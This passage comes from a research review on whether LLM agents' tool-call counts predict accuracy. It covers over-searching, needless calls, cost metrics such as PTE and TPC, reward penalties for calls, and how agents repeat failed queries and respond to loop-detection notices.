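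That relationship is partly a result of how hallucination is measured. A true fact can count as a hallucination if the model remembers it from training, but not if a tool returns it. Models that start with a high hallucination rate also have more room to improve. The three largest reductions, of 34 to 44 percentage points, came from models that began at 65% to 71%. Qwen3-8B began at 11%, so it could not have improved by more than 11 points however many calls it made.

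### Whether the calls succeed

Counting tool calls does not distinguish those that return an error from those that return the missing fact. *RETOOL-VIDEO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks at both the number of calls and the share that succeeded. Its agent answers questions about videos using tools that find clips, inspect frames and transcribe speech, and others that filter, merge and count the results. The agent's average accuracy over three benchmarks was stable between one and four calls and showed no steady improvement after that. The share of calls that succeeded was more closely related to accuracy than the number of calls was, although the paper gives no coefficients for either.

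Difficulty could also explain this result. When a video is clear and the event is obvious, the agent can more easily get usable results from its tools and answer the question. Training may also have affected the relationship, because Liu and colleagues rewarded the agent mainly for correct answers but subtracted a penalty for repeated probing and for runs that reached the step limit. An agent trained this way should make fewer useless calls than one trained only for correctness.

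The tools were useful even though there was no improvement beyond four calls. Before any of this training, the model scored 47.6% on MLVU, a benchmark of long videos, when it answered directly and 74.6% with the tools. Another comparison suggests that badly formed calls can reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues let the agent issue several calls at once but removed the component that turns a vague request into valid calls. This version scored 63.2% on MLVU, compared with 70.5% when they also removed the ability to issue several calls at once. It also scored lower on Video-MME, but slightly higher on MVBench, which has shorter videos. They suspect that the additional calls brought in noisy results, but they do not report how many calls each version made.

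When an agent has to change something, very short runs fail because they leave work undone. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks in 32 applications such as calendars, databases and online shops. In one task, the agent has to collect students' programs from email, run each of them and enter the marks in a course system. A script then checks the marks, and a run that stops after two calls cannot pass.

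Beyond that minimum, more turns don't necessarily bring progress. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks and averaged 20.2 turns, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 26.8 turns and did no better. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but the comparison fits a pattern in which weaker agents spend turns on detours and repairs. Li and colleagues identify poor tracking of tool errors and trouble handling long records as major weaknesses of all the models they tested. An agent that overlooks a rejected update may make many more calls on a task it has already failed.

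### Expensive runs and long runs

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report that attempts with higher computing costs tend to be less accurate, and infer that using more tools does not by itself improve answers. They tested open models on mathematics, factual questions and questions that need both searching and calculation. However, their measure of cost is not a count of calls. For an attempt with k turns, it is

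PTE = Σ (Pᵢ + γLᵢDᵢ), with i running from 1 to k.

A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. Pᵢ is the number of tokens the model must read in turn i, including everything already in the record. Dᵢ is the number of tokens it writes in that turn, and Lᵢ is the length of the record before it starts writing. The constant γ depends on the model and the hardware, and converts the resources used for writing into an equivalent amount of reading. PTE stands for "prefill token equivalents", where prefill is the reading stage.

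Two invented runs show how far this measure can differ from a call count. In both, γ is 0.002 and the model writes 200 tokens in each of three turns. In the first run, the record is 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens long at the start of the three turns. Reading adds 6,000 and writing adds 0.002 × 6,000 × 200 = 2,400, for a total of 8,400. In the second run, the first call returns a long web page, so the record lengths are 1,000, 11,000 and 12,000 tokens. The total is then 33,600, four times as high with the same number of calls.

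A negative relationship between PTE and correctness could therefore come from long web pages, long reasoning, more calls or some mixture of these. It could also come from harder questions, which tend to increase all three. One model, Tongyi DeepResearch, had an extremely high PTE because it repeatedly failed to format its calls correctly, which is a different problem from searching too much.

Comparisons between models also give mixed results. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, many models scored around 70% while their costs differed by a factor of ten or more. On AIME 2025, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering scored 16.7 points higher than the standard version, at 1.8 times the cost. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning version scored 3.4 points lower at 4.2 times the cost. The extra computation was worthwhile on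 problems that required reasoning, but not on questions that a quick search could answer.

### When the sign is negative, flat or positive

| Study | What varies | Outcome | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, AgentFounder | Calls per attempt, one agent | Accuracy | Negative, except at zero calls |
| Lan and colleagues | Sub-agent calls per question, one agent | Accuracy | Negative |
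| Tao and colleagues | Tool use, across models | Accuracy | No consistent direction |
| Tao and colleagues | Questions to the user, across models | Accuracy | Positive |
| Ravi and colleagues | Code runs, across models | Accuracy | Modestly positive |
| Sui and colleagues | Calls per conversation, across models | Fall in hallucination rate | Positive |
| Liu and colleagues | Calls per question, one agent | Accuracy | Flat up to four calls, then irregular |
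| Su and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy* | Computing cost per attempt | Accuracy | Negative |

The correlation between call count and accuracy tends to be negative when a single agent works on short-answer questions of mixed difficulty and decides when to stop. The results for AgentFounder and SearchSwarm are what one would expect under these conditions even if each call slightly improved accuracy.

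Across models, the total number of tool calls often has little relation to accuracy. A capable model may make few calls because it plans well or many because it keeps working on a hard question, while a weak one may stop early or repeat itself. These behaviors affect the correlation in opposite directions, so the result depends on which models the researchers include.

More calls go with higher accuracy when the count includes only calls that return something the agent needs and cannot easily work out alone, such as an error message from Lean or a clue from the user. Longer runs should also do better on tasks that require many separate actions, at least up to the number of calls the work requires. Another search of the scientific literature can plausibly turn up something new, which may explain the positive result in SciExplore.

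## Calls that were not needed

### When a call is worth making

An inequality makes exact the rule that a call's expected benefit must outweigh its cost. Let p₀ be the chance that the agent answers correctly without the call and p₁ the chance that it does so with the call. Let R be the value of a correct answer and c the extra cost of calling. The call is worth making if

R(p₁ − p₀) > c.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent condition in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* by comparing the expected payoffs of the two choices. In the invented cases below, a correct answer earns 1 point and a search subtracts 0.05 points.

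| Question | p₀ | p₁ | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure date | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| A familiar capital city | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| A familiar fact, with misleading search results | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.06 | −0.11 |

Searching for the capital makes the agent slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify the search. The search that returns misleading results lowers accuracy. Researchers call both kinds of search wasteful, but only the harmful kind could help explain why agents that make more calls are often less accurate.

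In a longer run, p₀ changes with every result the agent reads. *Search Wisely* (2025) therefore defines over-search step by step, as a search for an answer the model could have derived from its own knowledge and the earlier steps. The test interrupts the agent just before it searches and has it answer from memory. The opposite error, under-search, is skipping a search and getting the step wrong.

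### Need, utility and what the model perceives

Wu and colleagues distinguish a model's need for a tool from the tool's utility, Δ = s₁ − s₀, which is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. A model needs help on a task if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. Need depends only on the model and the task, whereas utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. A model can therefore need help and still gain nothing from calling the tool.

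They ran each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. To measure *perceived need*, they asked the model whether it knew the answer or needed help, without mentioning any tool. They treated a decision to call the tool as *perceived utility*, meaning the model expected the tool to help. This inference is loose, because a model that calls the tool out of habit would also be counted as expecting help.

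In the main test, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other entities taken from real chat logs. The score is the share of checkable claims that a second model, with web access, judged correct. The figures in brackets are the share of tasks on which the model searched.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
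|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and missed a gain of 13 points, so under-use can do as much harm as overuse. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from always searching, because its improvements and losses nearly cancelled out. The last column shows whichever score was higher, so chance also raises its values.

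For GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands. The model needed help on 350 entities, and forcing it to search moved 154 of these (44%) to a higher band. Of the 150 entities it already described well, 48 (32%) dropped to a lower band. Some of these drops may be small, since the high band begins at 0.9 and one false claim can push a paragraph below that. Noise in the scoring can also move a paragraph out of the top band but not above it. Searching left the band unchanged for 290 of the 500 entities.

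A model can need a tool and still do worse by calling it, as Llama 3.2 3B did on word problems with very large numbers. It called a calculator 97% of the time and got 2% right, but it scored 14% when its calls counted on only a fifth of the problems. The model clearly needed help with the arithmetic, but it often failed to use the calculator properly.

Models' own reports of whether they needed help did not reliably predict their tool calls either. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called tools when it had reported needing help, while GPT-5.5 sometimes called them after reporting that it did not. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured need separately for each of four models, since a problem that one model can solve alone may be too hard for another. Whether a model needed a tool did not match whether it called one in 26.5%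 to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones.

### Paying for help that lowers the score

A model cannot easily predict what a search will return, so a bad decision to call is partly excusable. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty by stating the score penalty for help and the help's reliability in the prompt. Seven open models answered 2,291 four-option multiple-choice questions. On each question, a model could answer alone or consult an expert whose answer would replace its own.

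A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, and a wrong answer earned 0. Consulting the expert cost a fixed fee f and a waiting cost w, whether or not the expert was right. The researchers combined three levels of expert accuracy (60%, 80% and 95%), three fees and six waiting costs, which gives 54 conditions. If z is the model's chance of being right alone and a is the expert's accuracy, asking gives the higher expected score when

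z < a − f − w.

If an expert is right 80% of the time, and asking carries a fee of 0.1 and a waiting penalty of 0.1, a model should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 60%. You et al. estimated that chance from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options in a separate prompt that did not mention an expert.

At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, asking the expert earns at most −0.5 points even when the expert is right, while a model that answers wrongly on its own earns 0. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. A further experiment tested 46 models with an expert that was right 80% of the time and no fixed fee. At the same penalty, 28 models asked clearly more than 5% of the time, including 16 that asked more than half the time. The other 18 may have avoided the loss almost entirely.

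Adding a small deduction for waiting sometimes made models ask the expert more often. When the deduction rose from 0 to 0.1, asking should have fallen by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points, but in four of the seven models it rose by 12.0 to 14.4 points. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. With no deduction for asking, five models asked more when the prompt added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, so mentioning a wait seems to have drawn attention to the expert. This cannot be the whole explanation, because asking also rose in all seven models, by varying amounts, when the prompt gave the expected score of consulting.

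The models seem to have asked for help based on their own uncertainty, largely ignoring both the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for asking. They asked more often on questions where their confidence was low. But when the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, with no deduction for asking, the rate at which they asked changed by between −4.3 and 5.6 percentage points, compared with an expected increase of 42.0 to 72.4. The models may have been maximizing correct answers rather than points. That could explain their weak response to the deduction, since a model that is 50% sure is more likely to be right if it consults an 80% expert, but not their weak response to the expert's accuracy.

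The seven models had trouble combining accuracies and costs into a decision. Given only those figures, they chose the better action in 58.5% to 69.0% of cases, where always asking or always answering would have scored 50%. When the prompt gave both expected scores, they chose correctly in 83.4% to 99.7% of cases. Poor number comparison was not the problem, since every model could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time.

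In the main test, You et al. turned reasoning off, so the models could not work this out in writing, and read each decision from the probabilities of the first symbol of the reply. They had also selected models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when help from an 80% expert was free. The rates may therefore not apply to agents that reason at length before each call.

In a more realistic version, eight models answered general-knowledge questions and could call a tool that returned the answer of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. You et al. then used the inequality, instead of the models' own decisions, to choose between the same two stored answers. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' choices. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well, so these gains did not require knowing which questions a model would get wrong.

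Training the models on such decisions reduced the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but it also made them more likely to choose differently under conditions with the same expected score. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found similarly large differences between models in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, where a model could decide a case itself or pass it on. A model's size did not predict how readily it passed cases on.

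The highest fee makes asking the expert a losing choice. A reliable expert could still have given more correct answers than the model alone, so the lower scores do not show that accuracy was lower.

### Calls on questions the model can already answer

Zeng and colleagues tested directly for lost accuracy by giving 16 models GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for that model if at least half of these attempts were correct, and as complex otherwise. The model then made eight more attempts in which it could choose to run Python code. The table gives group averages.

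| Models | Simple: accuracy without and with Python | Simple: calls | Complex: accuracy without and with Python | Complex: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 93.2%, 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4%, 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Models trained to reason with tools | 93.2%, 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3%, 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Other open models | 95.8%, 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1%, 15.6% | 0.93 |

The models called Python almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones, and on average they did worse on the simple problems when Python was available. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on these problems fell from 88.6% to 39.4%, while Qwen3-32B's fell by only 1.6 points. SimpleTIR-7B, however, gained 7.1 points while making 1.2 calls per simple problem.

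The grouping somewhat exaggerates the losses, because problems were classed as simple if the model did well on them without Python, and some of that success was luck. Recombining the two groups removes this bias. Accuracy over all the problems still falls, from about 95.3% to 91.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 85.2% to 83.0% for Gemini 3, but by less than on the simple problems alone.

It is less clear that the calls caused the losses. On its simple problems, GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while making only one call per ten attempts. For the calls to account for the whole loss, over 40% of the attempts with a call would have had to turn from right to wrong, even if no attempt contained more than one call. On simple AIME problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 99.75% to 52.25%. A drop that large suggests a problem with the tool set-up as well as with the decision to call.

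A tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't call it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory, then repeated the questions with a related but useless tool available. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tools, but when a weather tool was available, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

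This model seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. When Paturi and colleagues added an instruction that tools are optional and do not restrict the model's general knowledge, Flash-Lite recovered to 64.4%. The tool had hardly affected two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Python is more relevant to mathematics than a weather tool is to naming an instrument, so the effect could be smaller in Zeng and colleagues' test.

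Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate the two sources of loss. They run a model on each question with and without access to a tool, and note whether it calls the tool when it can. If the model is right without access but wrong with it, they count the loss as *call harm* if it called the tool and *schema harm* if it didn't. The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt. They tested two models that could crop and enlarge parts of a picture. Training reduced mainly schema harm in one and mainly call harm in the other.

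The same research also found many cases where a model should have called a tool but didn't. Ma and colleagues inspected 100 wrong answers that one trained model gave without using its available tool, all on questions it also got wrong when it had no tool. They judged that 82 of them needed a call.

Needless calls on easy questions cannot by themselves explain a negative correlation between calls and accuracy. Most of these runs still end in a correct answer, so the extra calls raise the correlation unless they considerably reduce accuracy.

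### Do models misjudge what they know?

Zeng and colleagues propose that models call too often partly because they underestimate their own knowledge. To test this, they had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools and compared the success rate with the number of calls when Python was available. The number of calls hardly depended on the success rate, whereas a model with a good sense of its limits should call less on problems it nearly always solves. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, though in the earlier test it averaged only 0.56 calls on simple GSM8K problems.

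This is good evidence that calls do not depend on ability, but it does little to explain why. Zeng and colleagues did not measure the models' estimates of their own chances of solving a problem. A model that correctly predicted it could solve the problem but called Python by default would produce the same flat pattern.

Habit is another plausible explanation for unneeded calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and telling models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Stronger discouragement reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Cheng and colleagues divide the decision into recognizing whether a tool is needed and acting on that recognition, and find that models often fail at the second step. For most open models, Wu and colleagues could predict whether a tool was needed more accurately from the model's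 internal activity than from its own statements. Some models therefore appear to have usable information about their limits that does not determine when they call tools.

The second piece of evidence is a training experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They collected pairs of responses to GSM8K training problems, one with few calls and one with many, and used direct preference optimization to make the response with few calls more likely and the other less likely. ReTool-32B's calls fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by about 3%. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by 22.7% and its accuracy rose by about 1%.

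Zeng and colleagues interpret this as aligning the models' perceived knowledge with their real knowledge. But the preferred responses had fewer calls, so the models could have simply learned to call less. A better sense of their limits should reduce calls on easy problems but preserve most calls on hard ones. ReTool-32B partly fits this pattern. Its calls per problem fell from 2.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, however, they fell from 3.1 to 1.2.

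The accuracy results are also uneven. Qwen3-8B lost ten points on AIME 2024 and gained about seven on AIME 2025, and each set has only 30 problems. After training, ReTool-32B did better while making far fewer calls, so many of its earlier calls were unnecessary. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model had ever misjudged what it knew.

### Do rewards for the final answer cause needless calls?

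The other proposed cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Often the only reward is for a correct final answer, so c in the inequality is zero and a call is justified even if p₁ is only slightly higher than p₀. This training also usually gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, so it can reinforce a useless call that happened to precede a right answer.

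During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from making 2.2 calls per attempt on AIME problems to making 6.8. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose from 10.4% to 40.0%, so many of the new calls may have been useful. Zeng and colleagues argue that the model exceeded a reasonable maximum number of calls, which they estimated from correct attempts made before reinforcement learning. But the trained model could solve harder problems, which may require more calls.

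Their experiment with a different reward is more convincing. They continued training the same models but subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct attempt. The 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, averaged over the three test sets, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The 32B model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 while its accuracy rose slightly. On AIME 2025, the 7B model's calls fell from 8.6 to 2.5 and it still scored about the same. So at least by the end of training, most of the calls were unnecessary, and a small penalty was enough to remove them.

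Search agents can also learn to make unnecessary calls. In *SAAS* (2026), an agent trained on final answers alone searched on every question it could have answered from memory. Rewarding calls directly can be much worse. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested a reward for making all the calls that a chemistry question required, with no penalty for extra ones. The model made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering. When the reward also accounted for unnecessary calls, the number of calls per question stayed within 0.1 of the number needed.

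Rewarding only the final answer does not always lead an agent to make more tool calls. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent that could zoom in on parts of a picture to answer questions about spatial relations. It used the tool in about 20% of attempts early in training and about 2% later, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. An agent that never had the tool reached 58.1%, so early use may have helped the first agent learn. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on number puzzles raised calls from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy also improved.

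A reward for correctness alone does not penalize tool calls. During training with such a reward, a model tends to make more calls if its attempts with calls succeed more often, as with code for competition mathematics, and can almost stop making them if the tool adds little. Models overuse tools when training has encouraged calls in general and nothing discourages the ones that make no difference.

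### Searching for answers that do not exist

Some questions have no answer to find, so searching for one cannot help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concern the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The correct response to these questions is to abstain, which here includes pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

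Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the second change. Its rate of correctly abstaining on unanswerable questions fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rate for the other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly. For most of these models, search helped far more on answerable questions than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

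A second experiment, by Xie and colleagues, tests the effect of searching more directly. It raised the number of searches that the model o4-mini could make from 0 to 19. The model's accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then leveled off. But it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions, perhaps because more searching turns up passages that seem to support an answer. Models abstained more often when the retrieved text itself indicated that the question had no answer.

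To weigh accuracy against cost, Xie and colleagues introduced *Tokens Per Correctness*, or TPC:

TPC = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500n) / number of correct responses.

The sum runs over all questions. For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, including search results, and n is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices for models and search services. A correct abstention counts as a correct response.

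Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and reads 100 per question, which count as 225 tokens in the TPC, and is right half the time. Its TPC is 450. If it then makes one search per question and reads another 2,000 tokens, and its accuracy rises to 70%, the count per question becomes 1,225 and the TPC 1,750. The TPC has almost quadrupled even though searching made the model much more accurate, so a rising TPC doesn't prove that the extra searches were useless. The number of extra tokens per additional correct answer is more informative, and here it is 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000.

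TPC is still useful for comparing conditions in which accuracy barely changes. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of documents, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention stayed about the same. But average TPC rose from 732.5 to 2,606.7, which they attribute to additional searches. The questions and models were the same, so the agents apparently searched more because the results were worse.

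For most models, the most expensive responses were wrong answers to unanswerable questions, where the models often searched repeatedly. A benchmark with many such questions will produce long runs that end in wrong answers, even when the model would also have been wrong without searching.

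## Repeated queries that yield nothing new

An agent that fails to find a missing fact may try much the same call again. Because stuck agents may repeat themselves, repetition can add to the negative correlation between calls and accuracy even if it does no harm. Most models seldom make exactly the same call twice in one task, though a few do so often. Coding agents more often keep trying one failed approach with different details.

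### Four kinds of repetition

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which Gemini-3-Flash has to find out whether the film director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. Its first search uses that question and fails, as does its second, "What were the occupations of director John Schlesinger?" The model then drops the word "director" from the query, and when that fails too, repeats it word for word.

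Dropping "director" is *rewording*, because the agent is asking for the same information in slightly different words. The last search is an *exact repetition*, with the same tool and arguments.

Other kinds of repetition are visible only over several steps. In a *cycle*, the agent keeps repeating a few actions in the same order, such as reading a file, editing it and running a failing test. In *strategic fixation*, it changes the arguments but keeps to an approach that has already failed. In one dialogue from Gholami and colleagues' benchmark, a user asks GPT-4o-mini when the Lakers will play their first home game this year. The agent makes ten requests for games from the 2023 season, and each returns an error or another team's games.

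Rewording is the hardest of these to judge, because a search engine may return different pages for a different wording. A useful rewording adds or corrects something. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that does neither, in which a model searches for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then for "2025 real GDP growth Turkey".

### When a retry is justified

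Gholami and colleagues have a judge model score how efficiently an agent used its tools. Its instructions sort every call into one of four categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Efficient call | Brings new information and belongs to a minimal route to the answer |
| Redundant call | Repeats earlier work, adds nothing, or was avoidable with better planning |
| Justified attempt | Was a reasonable thing to try but returned an error or nothing useful |
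| Justified retry | Repeats a call because the earlier result failed, was incomplete or was ambiguous, or because the tool's results change from moment to moment |

The judge has to decide from the call, its arguments and the earlier conversation, not from what the call returned. A sensible search that finds nothing therefore counts as justified and doesn't lower the score.

However, the category of justified retries is too broad. Under these instructions, Gemini's word-for-word repeat could count as justified simply because the previous search had failed. A better rule would require some reason to expect a different result. The judge's form also has no place to list justified retries, although the instructions require that category.

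One dialogue shows how lenient the score can be. GPT-5.4-mini was looking for a Samsung phone and requested a list of brands, but the list was cut off at Lenovo. It requested the list three more times, using a call that had no arguments to change, and never got past Lenovo. The judge still gave it 0.75 out of 1 for efficiency.

Across the nine models in this benchmark, the efficiency score mostly reflects the number of calls, with a Spearman correlation of −0.97 between the published averages. The correlation between calls per dialogue and task success is −0.03, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. GLM-5.2 made the most calls, 17.4 per dialogue, and completed 67.9% of its requests, while GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest, 3.6, and completed 56.3%.

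### How researchers detect repetition

A program can find exact repetition by comparing tool names and arguments. Studies use different thresholds, so their published rates are hard to compare. Otani and colleagues count any call identical to one made earlier in the same task. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, count repetition only when three identical calls occur in a row. They tried a threshold of two in a pilot study, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved on by itself after all three pairs of identical calls in its unassisted runs.

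To detect reworded queries, Stojanovska and colleagues give a judge model two consecutive queries about the same item. The model labels them as the same search if they differ only in word order, formatting or synonyms. Its labels agreed substantially with those of three human annotators. But it compares only the queries, so two queries labeled as the same search may occasionally have returned different pages.

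Yang and colleagues use rules to detect longer patterns in coding agents. To find cycles, they label each action by its function, such as a search, an edit or a failed test, and look for a sequence of at least three labels that occurs three times in a row. In the pilot study, tool names alone could not be used to distinguish an unproductive loop from ordinary editing and testing.

For strategic fixation, they turn each step into a list of numbers that represents the tool, its arguments, the length of the agent's reasoning, the length of the result, the running time and whether an error occurred. They then compare stretches of w steps, where w is 3, 5 or 8. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the jth steps of two stretches, the distance between the stretches is

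d = √[(1/w) Σ ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖²], with j running from 1 to w.

The detector reports fixation when the last three stretches are all within a distance of 1.10 of one another. Another rule detects *failure inertia*, in which a tool fails twice with the same error within eight steps and the agent changes nothing in the program or its environment between the two failures.

These rules measure similarity, but similar steps can still make progress. For example, an agent may deliberately trigger the same error repeatedly to study a bug. Yang and colleagues had another model, Kimi-K3, read the steps around each detection. It rejected 38% of the detections of fixation, 40% of those of cycles and 27% of those of failure inertia.

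### How often agents repeat themselves

Otani and colleagues compared two ways of planning. A step-by-step agent runs the usual loop of one call at a time. A plan-first agent writes out the whole sequence of calls before making any, and revises the remaining steps only if a call fails. The agents answered database questions, including those in GrailQA and GraphQ, and sets of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent made exactly the same call more than once.

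| Model | GrailQA: step-by-step, plan-first | GraphQ: step-by-step, plan-first | HotpotQA: step-by-step, plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.3%, 1.9% | 35.8%, 0.0% | 45.5%, 5.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.0%, 0.3% | 3.1%, 0.3% | 39.5%, 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1%, 0.7% | 1.4%, 0.8% | 0.6%, 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2%, 2.6% | 1.1%, 1.6% | 0.4%, 1.5% |

The high rates come almost entirely from Gemini-3-Flash and, on HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-235B repeated calls slightly more often when it planned first. A weaker search tool made Gemini repeat calls more often. When the tool retrieved one document per query instead of ten, Gemini repeated a call in 66.9% of HotpotQA tasks when working step by step and in 13.9% when planning first.

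Otani and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference but do not test them. A plan-first agent reconsiders only after a failure, so it has fewer chances to retry on impulse. When it does reconsider, it must write a new plan for the rest of the task, which may lead it to change its overall approach. In the Schlesinger task, the plan-first agent turned to the other director in the question and made its searches more specific.

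Repetition did not always come with a large loss of accuracy. Gemini scored 15.4 points lower on GrailQA and 17.2 points lower on GraphQ when it worked step by step than when it planned first. GPT-5-mini scored only 1.2 points lower on HotpotQA, despite repeating calls in 39.5% of the tasks. The agents could retry after a failed call at most eight times, so an agent that kept sending the same query might have used up chances to try something better.

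Reworded searches were also a minority in the study by Stojanovska and colleagues. They asked four models for facts about several independent items, such as the publication years of five books. Some agents searched the web themselves, while others gave the items to sub-agents to search for. In 9% of 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches for the same item, the second search reworded the first. The rate was 7% for agents that searched directly and 11% with sub-agents, mainly because GPT-5's rate rose from 8% to 19%. The highest rate for any model on any set of questions was 31%, for Qwen3-30B on questions about Nobel laureates.

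In the other 91% of pairs, the agent changed the query, but often not in a way that addressed the previous failure. For example, after searching for the release year of "Desertion", Claude Sonnet 4.5 added "book film movie" and four different years to the query.

### What happens when agents are told they are repeating themselves

Yang and colleagues studied 1,080 runs in which three models tried to fix 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java. When a monitoring program detected a problem, it sent the agent a brief notice, a notice with fixed advice, the same brief notice included with the tool's output, or advice written by another model, depending on the run.

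The program looked for four forms of repetition and for edits to files that the agent had not read. The number of runs includes every detection, while the other columns count only the cases that the judge confirmed. For exact repetition and unread files, the program's own rules determined which cases were valid.

| Problem | Runs with a detection | Cases counted | Agent stopped | Agent stopped and changed its approach |
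|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 34 | 164 | 80 (49%) | 20 (12%) |
| Cycle | 42 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 19 (66%) |
| Strategic fixation | 570 | 1,134 | 715 (63%) | 699 (62%) |
| Failure inertia | 101 | 110 | 100 (91%) | 100 (91%) |
| Editing an unread file | 36 | 86 | 67 (78%) | 41 (48%) |

Agents stopped in 64% of the 1,523 cases and made a real change in 58%. The exception was exact repetition, where agents often stopped but later began another series of identical calls. To count as making a real change in those cases, an agent had to avoid any later series of identical calls, whereas for cycles, fixation and failure inertia, the judge looked at three steps at most after the message.

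Advice from another model, one of the message types, heavily influences these totals because it accounted for 1,124 of the 1,841 original detections of fixation, most of them on consecutive steps. Across all five problems, a brief notice led to a real change in 68% of cases, compared with 53% to 59% for the more elaborate messages.

Agents might also have stopped repeating themselves without being told. Yang and colleagues' pilot study gives some idea of how often, because it included runs without messages on which they ran the same detector for similar stretches of steps. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same pattern returned after 22 of 36 detections (61%) without messages and 14 of 28 (50%) with them. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, it returned after 12 of 19 (63%) without messages and 6 of 17 (35%) with them. This suggests that the messages helped, but there are few cases and each model attempted each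 task once per condition.

The messages had little effect on the number of bugs fixed. The three models fixed a total of 101 bugs in 270 attempts without messages, and between 99 and 105 with each of the four kinds of message. The result fits the view that repetition is mainly a sign that the agent is stuck, though the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

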